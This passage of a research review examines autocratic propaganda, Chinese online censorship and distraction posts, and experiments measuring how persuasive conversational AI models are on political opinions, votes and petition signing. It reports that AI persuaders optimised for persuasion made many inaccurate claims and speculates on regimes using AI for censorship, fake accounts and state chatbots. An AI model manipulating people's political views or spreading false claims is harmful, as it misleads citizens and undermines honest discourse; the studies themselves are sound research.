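Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter studied actual protests instead of stated intentions. Their book, *Propaganda in Autocracies*, used over eight million articles from state-run newspapers in 59 countries. According to Huang's (2024) review of the same name, they found that regimes without meaningful elections publish absurdly flattering propaganda, about four times as favourable to the government as Fox News is to Republicans. Regimes that face some electoral constraint publish more neutral and credible news. The Carters argue that regimes without meaningful elections want to dominate citizens, while those under electoral constraint want to persuade them. Huang accepts the correlation but doubts that elections cause the difference, because a ruler who dominates society can both make elections meaningless and make newspapers print anything.

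Carter and Carter (2023) report in the chapter *Propaganda and Protest* that a spike in pro-regime propaganda is associated with 10% lower odds of a protest the next day. If the chance of a protest was 20%, it would fall to about 18%. Half of the effect disappears within two to five days, about as fast as the effects of American campaign messages fade. Their earlier article, *Propaganda and Protest in Autocracies* (2021), used data from 30 countries and found a larger effect (15%) that lasted longer.

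Governments choose when to publish propaganda and may send out extra police when they do, so these correlations could partly reflect policing. To address this for China, the Carters used the anniversaries of separatist movements in Tibet and Xinjiang, when a national newspaper, *Workers' Daily*, prints more references to "stability" and "harmony". Chinese readers widely understand these words as threats of repression. Most people in eastern China don't know the dates, so a fall in protests there should be due to the newspaper. The Carters estimate that doubling these references halves the number of protests over the following week.

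That is a huge effect, and Huang asks how *Workers' Daily* could produce it when few people read the paper and its social media posts often get no comments. Other newspapers may have printed similar threats, or the authorities may have tightened security across the country on those dates. Either could explain the fall in protests, but a fall caused by tighter security would not be an effect of propaganda.

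The book also includes a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody has to reveal their answer to the sensitive one. According to CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University, the Carters found that Chinese propaganda could make citizens less inclined to protest by reminding them to be afraid, but found no evidence that it changed their beliefs. This supports Huang's results with a method that gives people less reason to lie.

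### Opponents in Venezuela and Turkey

China's government is strong, so its citizens may not need much convincing. Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro was a harder test, because the country was in crisis and people disagreed about how strong the government was. In *A difficult test for hard propaganda*, Lutscher and Donnay (2025) asked Venezuelans in 2020 to compare propaganda images with more neutral government pictures. The preprint reports that even people who considered the government weak thought the propaganda images conveyed more strength, although the researchers had expected reactions to depend on people's existing views of the government's strength. Participants also became less willing to join protests but more motivated to challenge the regime, much like Huang's participants in China.

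Venezuelans did not always watch such displays when they had a choice. Maduro's predecessor, Hugo Chávez, often took over the public airwaves without notice. *The Limits of Propaganda* uses television ratings to show that the audience for opposition news fell the most during these broadcasts, and that the drop was larger among people with cable. Viewers who switch off can't be persuaded by what the president says, but they know he has just taken over their channel, so the broadcast may still signal his strength to them.

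The largest experiments took place in Turkey, where opposition parties compete in unfair elections. Researchers showed 2,312 people in late 2022 and 3,974 people in April and May 2023 either a government video or nature scenes. One of the videos celebrated the nation's unity against its enemies, from the battle of Gallipoli to the failed coup of 2016. After watching, government supporters felt a stronger sense of belonging, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Opponents also felt a stronger sense of belonging, but they became more anxious and angrier. Anxiety tends to discourage protest and anger tends to encourage it, so the net effect on protest could have been positive or negative.

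*The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda*, by Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues, compares these results with the experiment in Venezuela and one in the United States. Hard propaganda lowered opponents' stated likelihood of joining a protest by six to seven points in Venezuela in 2020 and Turkey in 2022. The effect in Turkey fell to about zero in 2023, during a close presidential campaign. In the United States, images that the Trump administration used during the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests made its opponents more willing to protest.

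Lutscher and colleagues suggest that hard propaganda can't deter people who have already mobilised. This fits the example of the march, because someone who can see crowds at opposition rallies has good reason to put p above one third. Another possibility is that Turkish opponents had seen so much propaganda by 2023 that one more video made no difference, but the video made them just as angry and anxious as before. The American result may be due to democracy, which gave Americans less reason to fear punishment, or to the protests already under way, and we can't tell which from a single case.

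The Turkish results also help us judge whether such surveys measure deterrence or only caution. In 2022, half of the opponents who saw the video thought the government was running the survey, compared with 16% of those who saw nature scenes. In 2023, the figures were 61% and 19%. If suspicion alone made people hide their willingness to protest, the video should have had at least as large an effect in 2023. It had almost none, so caution probably isn't the main explanation for the earlier result.

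Deterrence therefore seems weakest when a regime is in most trouble, which is also what Yang and Zhu concluded from China's zero-COVID reversal.

### What cheap AI text would do to the signal

None of these experiments varied the cost of a message or told people that AI had written it, so the effect of AI on this kind of propaganda must be inferred.

If citizens infer a government's strength from the quantity of its propaganda, AI should weaken the signal. In the earlier example, a weak government that could fill the internet with praise for 1 unit instead of 10 would do so, and the praise would no longer distinguish it from a strong one. But much of the work of hard propaganda is getting people to take part. Asad's regime had to get soldiers to recite their dreams and shopkeepers to display his picture, and China has to get students into lecture halls. A language model makes none of this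 easier. Strong governments would probably rely more on displays of this kind, which weak ones still could not organize.

Huang's experiment gives some indirect support for this. Showing a survey participant a poem costs almost nothing, but it reduced willingness to protest. Huang attributes this to the poem reminding people of a propaganda campaign, and of a state, that they already knew to be powerful. In *Information Control in Autocracies*, Talgatova (2024) reviews the research and similarly concludes that propaganda, censorship, surveillance and repression work as one system. If so, AI slogans from a government with little power would deter few people, and they might still worsen opinions of it, as the poem did.

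AI could help a regime more by making support look widespread. Fake accounts that pass for ordinary citizens could lower p without changing what anyone thinks of the government. The 2018 experiment suggests that people readily believe propaganda has influenced others. Citizens who know that fake accounts are cheap may stop trusting online praise, but then they would have reason to distrust online opposition too. Someone who sees a thousand promises to attend a march can't tell how many come from people who will be there. This uncertainty mostly helps the government, which only needs people to stay at home. It should matter least where people can see the opposition's crowds, as in Turkey in 2023.

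## Censorship and distraction on the Chinese internet

A protest can also fail because the people who would have joined never hear about it, so a government that controls what people hear can stop a protest without being admired or feared. In Talgatova's summary, the political scientist Margaret Roberts divides censorship into three tools. Fear means punishing people for spreading information, so that others keep quiet. Friction makes information slower or harder to reach, for example by blocking a website or slowing a connection. Flooding buries information under other material. Determined people can get past friction and flooding, so both work best on people who don't much care about finding the information.

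### Which posts the censors remove

China's Great Firewall blocks foreign websites such as Google and YouTube, and keyword filters stop people from posting banned phrases. Users get around the filters with puns. For example, they mock the official goal of a "harmonious society" by writing "river crab", which sounds like "harmonious" in Chinese. Censors then read what gets through and delete some of it.

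King, Pan and Roberts studied these deletions in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). They downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites in 2011 before the censors reached them, and later checked which had disappeared. Censors trying to improve the government's image would be expected to delete criticism and leave praise, while censors trying to prevent crowds would be expected to delete everything about a protest, including praise for how the government handled it.

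The censors behaved much more like people trying to prevent crowds than people trying to silence criticism. When posts surged about an event that might bring people together, the share that censors removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points, according to a summary of the results by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. The share did not rise during surges about policies or other news. Censors removed critical and supportive posts about such events at about the same rate.

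Censors also targeted posts about non-political events. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour that iodine protects against radiation led to a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. Censors removed many posts about it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013). The only topics they always censored heavily were pornography and criticism of the censors.

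In the march example, one more complaint about the governor would hardly change p, the chance that enough others will come, but news that 500 people are already in the square could change it a lot. King and colleagues add that public complaints help the central government see which local officials are doing badly.

For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014), the same team submitted its own posts to 100 Chinese sites, randomly assigning texts to accounts. Posts criticising top leaders generally survived, while posts about real protests did not. But Talgatova cites later studies in which censors also removed criticism with no link to protest, particularly challenges to the Communist Party's political supremacy, and were more tolerant of complaints about the government's performance. So the line between complaining and organising was probably never absolute,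 and its position today can't be located from 2011 data.

### Posts that change the subject

The Chinese government also adds posts of its own. Journalists and scholars long believed that it hired up to two million people to argue with its critics online. They are known as the "50-cent party", because they supposedly earned half a yuan per post. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) tested this belief with leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southern China. The emails contained 43,757 posts that the writers had reported as completed work. Almost all the writers worked for government agencies, and the researchers found no evidence of extra pay or of bots.

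Hardly any of the posts argued with anyone. About 80% were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and most of the rest praised the government without answering its critics. Accounts that the researchers identified in 100 other counties posted similar material. To check that these accounts belonged to government writers, the researchers sent the owners private messages asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known government writers and 19% of other users.

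The posts came in bursts, some around events that could have led to unrest. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office circulated an email about them at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it had reported hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi's "China Dream".

King and colleagues estimate that the government writes 448 million such posts a year. They scaled up the leaked posts to about 154,000 a year for Zhanggong, or 0.53 for each internet user there, then extended this to the province and the country. But their calculation implies about 20 million internet users in the province at one step and uses 14.7 million at the next, which raises the result. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly to China's 618 million users gives about 328 million. Both figures are extrapolated from one district, so the evidence supports an estimate no more precise than hundreds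 of millions.

About half of these posts appear on government websites. The other 212 million make up roughly one in every 380 posts on commercial sites. (King and colleagues give one in 178, which seems to include the posts on government sites.) If the government spread so few posts evenly over the year, they could hardly drown out a conversation, though a burst might.

Nobody has measured whether the bursts work. King and colleagues infer from the bursts' timing and content that the aim is distraction, and they acknowledge that unmotivated officials might also write slogans because that is what propaganda offices do. Their explanation still makes sense, because arguing with a critic keeps attention on the critic's subject, whereas changing the subject may end the discussion. A government that thinks this way has limited use for AI that argues well.

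### Free access to news that few students wanted

Friction works only if people are unwilling to get around it. During the 2010s, software that bypassed China's Great Firewall was cheap, at between nothing and $25 a month, but only about 3% of internet users there regularly paid for it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested what would happen if the price fell to zero. The figures here are from their 2018 draft.

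In late 2015 Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and set aside the 331 who already used such software. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest 18 months of free access to a fast, reliable service. They also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news for four months, first with newsletters about blocked news sites and then with four quizzes. Each quiz paid $2.50 for an answer found on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Some students without access received the same materials, so that Chen and Yang could separate the effect of reading the news from the effect of being told about it.

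Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who received it activated the service, while 86% of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video site activated that within a week. Active users spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news. Chen and Yang could not see what the students read on these sites, but the students' browsing did not increase when politically sensitive news broke.

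The newsletters didn't change how much students read either, but the quizzes increased it, and the increase lasted after the payments stopped. Over the following year, encouraged students spent an average of 3.4 more minutes a week on the *New York Times* site than students with access alone. They read more when there was news that Chinese media had left out, such as the Panama Papers, a leak about hidden offshore wealth. When the free service ended, 23% of them paid to keep it.

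A few minutes a week went with large differences in what students knew and thought by the end of the experiment:

| Outcome | Encouraged students with access, compared with other students |
|---|---|
| Seven questions about censored news | 0.9 more correct answers |
| Expected growth of China's economy in 2017 | 5.9% instead of 6.8% |
| Satisfaction with the government's economic record (0 to 10) | 1.3 lower |
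| Trust in the central government (0 to 10) | 1.6 lower |
| Plans to apply to graduate school abroad | 13.5 percentage points more common |
| Taking part in protests | No detectable change |

Students who received the same encouragement but had no access did not change their views, so the researchers' apparent approval of foreign news doesn't explain the results. Students also don't seem to have hidden their opinions much. At the start, 69% said openly that they did not completely trust the central government, and an anonymous list experiment gave almost the same figure. The effects were larger among students who had been more favourable to the government. This resembles the result of the Russian experiment with Navalny's film, and is the opposite of what happened when Russian television reached hostile voters in Ukraine.

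Chen and Yang calculate a median persuasion rate of about 45% across all the outcomes, far above the estimates for Fox News. On another of their measures, which ranks all participants by their knowledge and views, the typical encouraged student moved only from the 47th percentile to the 55th. About a quarter of the participants dropped out by the final survey, though at similar rates in every group. But the effects lasted over a year after the quizzes ended, and few propaganda experiments have shown anything comparable.

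### Why demand was low

Chen and Yang think that the students showed little interest because they underestimated how much foreign news would add to what they already read, and could discover this only by reading it. The students' assessments of foreign news rose after they tried it, which supports this explanation. Habit could also explain why they kept reading, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. Fear doesn't explain the lack of interest very well, because a frightened student would not visit a forbidden site for a $2.50 prize. Most of the students also used the service to look at pornography at least once, although they knew that it logged their browsing. Fewer than 1% were unaware of censorship, so ignorance doesn't explain the lack of interest either.

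Sudden or obvious censorship can prompt people to seek out blocked information they would otherwise ignore, while gradual, familiar friction gives them no such prompt. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got software to get around the block and then visited other blocked sites for the first time.

News did not spread far by word of mouth. If one student learned of a censored event, a roommate's chance of knowing about it rose by only about 12 percentage points. In Chen and Yang's simulation, giving every student free access would raise the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers by 3 points. Adding the encouragement would bring it to 98%. They therefore think that better circumvention software would do little to weaken the system, but that anything that raises demand for uncensored news could, such as letting foreign newspapers advertise in China. This prediction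 also depends on the government not responding, and it surely would respond.

These results come mostly from students at an elite, liberal university, who may be more curious than other citizens but also better informed. The results suggest that much of the Chinese government's support depends on people not looking for news they could have found. If so, the government manufactures consent with very little persuasion. Losing that support would not necessarily lead to unrest, since the students who lost trust in the government planned to leave the country rather than protest.

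### West German television in East Germany

Outside media can even help a dictatorship. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance blocked the signal in most of the Dresden district. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this natural experiment with a once-secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter of 1988–89. In Dresden, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% elsewhere.

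East Germans who watched West German television supported the regime about as much as those who didn't, but people chose whether to watch. When Kern and Hainmueller corrected for this using differences in where the broadcasts could be received, watching raised agreement with three statements of support, such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany", by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. It also raised satisfaction with leisure opportunities by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They conclude that viewers mainly wanted entertainment, and that it made life under communism easier to bear.

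Applications to emigrate show the same pattern. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception had 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents a year, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. When the town of Weissenberg illegally put up a satellite dish, local officials begged their superiors to let it stay, saying residents had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications. The leadership legalised almost all private dishes in 1988.

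The survey result depends heavily on one unusual district, so its uncertainty is greater than the published standard errors. Even among districts that had West German television, emigration applications ranged from 2.4 per 1,000 in Schwerin to 11.8 in East Berlin. An earlier survey that used another town with poor reception gave similar results, which makes the finding more credible. But any extra contentment was not enough to save the regime, which collapsed within a year.

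Kern and Hainmueller's result fits the Chinese experiment better than it first appears to, because students with free access and no encouragement also used that access for almost everything except news. The effect of outside media on a regime seems to depend on whether people want the news or the entertainment, and a government can gain by letting in the entertainment.

### Where human labour is the limit

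Reading posts to censor them takes a lot of people. For their 2014 study, King and colleagues set up a private social media site in China and asked the software company how to censor it. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, which implies 50,000 to 75,000 censors in Chinese internet firms, not counting government employees. Two-thirds of the sites in their experiment reviewed some posts automatically, mostly by matching keywords, but this worked so badly that people had to correct the results.

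A language model could probably do most of this reading, because it can use context and recognise many of the puns that get past a keyword list. Much less is documented about how far models already do this in China than about the older system. Talgatova's 2026 review lists automated moderation among the changes that researchers have yet to catch up with.

The gain in speed might matter more than the savings in wages. In 2011 most deletions happened within 24 hours, according to Lantern, but a call to gather this evening can draw a crowd sooner than that. Software that correctly interpreted every post before publication could stop the call from reaching anyone.

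AI could also write the government's cheerleading posts, and make them more varied and harder to recognise as official. The benefit is uncertain because nobody knows how well human-written posts work. The amount of labour available to the government was not what kept students in Beijing from reading foreign news, so AI would affect that mainly by changing where people look for information, for example if they ask a censored chatbot.

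Officials could also remove too much if censorship became cheaper. If King and colleagues are right that the central government learns about bad local officials from public complaints, deleting every complaint would make it harder for the government to fix the problems that cause protests.

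## Paid conversations with AI and how far they change minds

If people asked a censored chatbot about politics, its influence would depend partly on how much a conversation with an AI model can change someone's mind. Researchers in Britain and the United States have measured this in large experiments. The immediate effects are much larger than those of contact from American political campaigns, and they seem to come mainly from how much information a model can supply in a few minutes. But most of the effect disappears within months, and the researchers paid participants for their attention, which a government would have to attract.

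### Model size, training and personal details

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models that were instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants received a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

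Conversations changed opinions more than written messages did. A 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Reading a short text therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but that study was much smaller and could easily have missed a difference of three points.

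Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained open models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness. A reward model, a second model that predicts how much each possible reply would change the listener's opinion, worked better. Using it to select the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every step added 2.3 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3. A small version of Meta's Llama went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

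The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) says that very small, widely available models can be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. That is true of the model that wrote the replies, but the reward model that scored them was a version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 conversations in which the researchers had measured changes in opinion. A government with its own AI developers could probably build such a system, but someone with a laptop could not easily do so from scratch.

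Personalisation made little difference, though many people had expected it to be the main danger. The researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had earlier found no detectable advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to each reader.

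A state with a file on every citizen would therefore gain little by having a model tailor its arguments to each person, at least if the files held only facts of this kind. No model in these studies had access to years of someone's private messages. Such records might also help a government choose whom to contact, a use of personal data that sometimes worked for American canvassers.

### Facts, accurate or not

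Some models received a simple instruction to be persuasive, while others were told to use one of seven strategies from persuasion research. Focusing on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's own experiences and listens without judgment.

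The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects across all the experimental conditions. This fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that American voters respond to specific information about candidates they know little about.

Overall, 81% of the AI models' claims were more accurate than not, but for the newer GPT-4o the share was only 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also estimates that a system with the most persuasive combination of model, training, strategy and personalisation would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they initially disagreed, but that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

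Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, sees "an extensive threat of misinformation" in such results. Yet the falsehoods don't seem to be what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it persuaded people no better, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. They got better evidence by comparing all the conditions. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that additional inaccurate ones made a model more persuasive. For a government, the main advantage of lying may be that a model can add false claims when it has run out of true ones.

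### Candidates in three countries

Chatbots changed opinions about politicians less than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters chat with a model that supported one of the two main candidates in a national election. They also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The table shows the gap, on a 100-point scale, between people whose chatbots argued for opposite sides. For Canada and Poland, the figures are from conversations where the model could use facts and personal details freely.

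| Contest | Participants analysed | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, voters without extreme views | 193 | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |

Each of these gaps combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, while the British study measured effects against a control group that heard no political argument, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. On average, a single conversation moved people by about half the gap. For the American candidates, that is roughly 1.4 points, slightly more than the 1.2 points that Coppock and colleagues found for a campaign advertisement, although the questions differed.

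Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, describe the effect as about four times that of an average advertisement. Their figure of 3.9 points is for likely Trump voters who talked to the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris, and people who disagreed with their chatbot moved the most. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though larger than one would expect from advertisements.

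The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. Canadians were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a candidate if their chatbot had supported that candidate rather than the opponent. The difference was 6 to 9 points in Poland and 2 to 3 in the United States.

Familiarity probably explains some of these differences. Americans had heard about Donald Trump for years, while few people in Massachusetts likely had settled views on psychedelics. But Canadian and Polish voters also had party labels to guide them, and their opinions shifted several times as much as Americans' did. The small effects in American general elections may therefore be a poor guide to other democracies, let alone dictatorships.

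Facts mattered here as well. When Lin and colleagues told the models to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In Poland, leaving out personal details reduced the gap by 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though all were told to be truthful.

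### AI against champion debaters

A 10-point effect is easier to judge if we know what a skilled person could achieve in the same setting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared recent models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations, most about British policies. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

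The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and earned bonuses for changing minds. Many returned for a second study after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows each group's effect compared with a non-political chat, and how far ahead the AI was.

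| Persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead is based only on the AI conversations from the second study.) Of the participants who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

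The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To see how much this mattered, the researchers made some of the models write replies of human length and wait as long as a debater would before sending them. The AI's lead over the coached debaters then fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it writes. The models, issues and instruction to rely on information stayed the same, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to the fast or slow version. If the models had been better than debaters at choosing arguments or gaining trust, they should have kept some of their lead when writing at the same length. The slower replies also didn't drive people away, since the conversations lasted about as many exchanges as before.

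The AI's extra words may persuade people because they contain more checkable claims, but this is less certain. Slowing the AI reduced the number of these claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment fell by only 6. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effects, and after adjusting for it, there was no detectable difference between humans and AI. But the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from the amount of text or the speed, so they cannot rule out that longer, quicker replies persuade people in some other way.

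Even if claims are the cause, they could work in several ways. Each claim might persuade a little, or a larger number might make it more likely that one of them matters to the listener. People might also assume that a long list means a strong case, without weighing each claim. This last possibility would help a government with weak arguments, and participants were poor at spotting errors. Whether people felt that their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

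### Differences between models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that a model with more facts is not always more persuasive. They tested seven models on 19,145 people in two American survey experiments about the minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants.

In the first experiment, chatbots raised the share of people supporting the immigration policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. Counting neutral answers as opposition can inflate both figures. The chatbots also had more time, since a typical conversation included over 600 words from the model, while the video lasted at most a minute. Still, an earlier study by some of the same researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so newer models seem to be more persuasive.

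In the second experiment, the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. The average effects were 18.7 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 14.7 for Google's Gemini 3 and 11.8 for xAI's Grok 4. These averages are uncertain because effects varied widely between issues and positions, but the order was the same on both issues. Developers have since released more capable models, so the ranking may have changed. Judging by this spread, a government limited to a weaker model might lose about a third of the effect, which would matter much less than failing to get people to talk to the chatbot.

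The researchers also gave half of the chatbots the fact-based instruction that had worked best in Britain. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but nearly halved GPT-5's, from 20.4 to 11.0. Across all conversations, naming sources and quoting numbers had no detectable association with persuasion. Urging people to take action outside the chat had the strongest association, although a chatbot may be more likely to suggest this once the person has changed their mind.

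These results conflict with the British ones less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues rated how prominently a chatbot used sources and statistics, not how many claims it made, and a conversation can contain dozens of claims without citing anything. Chen and colleagues also suspect that telling a model to avoid facts, as Lin and colleagues did, makes its replies worse in general. The experiment with slowed models doesn't have that problem. So it seems fairly safe to conclude that the number of claims matters, but a propagandist can't rely on the same instruction to make every model more persuasive.

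### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which AI models tried to get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

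The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. Signing also meant agreeing to receive emails from the organisation. In the study of expert persuaders, people who had talked to an AI gave Save the Children an average of 21 pence more out of a £1 bonus than people who had a non-political chat, while professional fundraisers raised donations by 7 pence.

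The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, neither figure rules out a moderate correlation. The first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

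Where participants said they had learned more, their opinions moved more, but they were no more likely to sign. Of the eight strategies, focusing on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. A mix of all the techniques, including emotional appeals and helping people plan when to act, raised it by 24 points.

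The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where chatbots made a candidate's existing supporters about 2 points more likely to say they would vote but had no detectable effect on turnout among the other side's supporters.

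For a regime with many sympathisers, getting them to act could be more useful than converting critics. German radio after 1933 seems to have worked partly this way, since it was associated with more denunciations in places with a history of antisemitism. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, so an AI that can get people to sign one may not be able to get them to enlist or report a neighbour.

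### How much lasts

Follow-up surveys found that some of the change in opinion persisted, but less of it after longer intervals.

| What the AI tried to change | Immediate effect | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British issues, using GPT-4o | About 9 points | 1 month | 36 to 42% of the effect |
| Preference between US candidates | Gap of 2.9 points | More than a month | About 26%, not distinguishable from zero |
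| Opinions on British policies, in the study with debaters | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Donations to Save the Children | 21 pence in the pound | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The American result is weaker than most summaries suggest. Vargiu and Nai write that about a third of the effect lasted a month. Lin and colleagues got that estimate, about 34%, by checking whether the people whose ratings changed most during the conversation still showed a change later, not by comparing people who had talked to opposing chatbots. They use simulations to argue that their method detects lasting effects more reliably.

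However, real ratings contain random error, and the simulations assume that people's first two ratings have none. Someone who happens to give an unusually low first answer will tend to give a more typical one both after the conversation and a month later, which looks like lasting persuasion even if the chatbot did nothing. The adjustment for the first answer removes only part of this problem. The direct comparison is safer, but it can't distinguish a small lasting effect from none.

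At the longest follow-up, in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions in the study with debaters had shrunk by about 85%, to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Some of the AI's effect had lasted for most of a year, which is longer than the effects of American campaign advertisements usually last. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months can't just reflect participants telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. This is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't show that the other 11 points were ever a real change of mind.

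### Attention, opposition and fear

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part in a paid study, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Participants could usually leave early, but most stayed. People using a chatbot at home have other things to do and may never bring up politics.

If a government got 5% of its citizens to have one conversation as effective as those in the study with debaters, average opinion across the country would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points after ten months. To shift opinion more, it would have to reach far more people or talk to the same people repeatedly. But when Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla hid persuasion in an everyday chatbot for eight weeks, it had little effect.

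Participants also didn't hear from an opposing side during the conversations. In an election, a rival campaign could use the same models, and a voter who heard from both sides might end up with their original opinion. The immediate effects are therefore a poor forecast for competitive elections, but the experiments more closely resemble a country where one government controls the chatbots. The changes in opinion might also fade more slowly there, because a censored press would keep repeating what the AI had said, whereas participants in Britain went back to newspapers and friends who disagreed with it.

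The participants lived in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland, where people can usually criticise a politician to a chatbot without worrying about who will read it. People who suspect that the police can read their chats might say they agree with a state chatbot even when they don't, and a survey would then count this as persuasion. They might also avoid discussing politics with it.

If chatbots persuade people largely by giving them facts they haven't heard, a state chatbot, like other state media, should have the most influence on new subjects. On familiar subjects, the facts people haven't heard mostly favour the opposition, as they did when students in Beijing read the *New York Times* and when Russians learned about Navalny's film. A government might therefore gain more by keeping chatbots from supplying those facts than by making its own chatbot more persuasive.

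## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by an everyday chatbot

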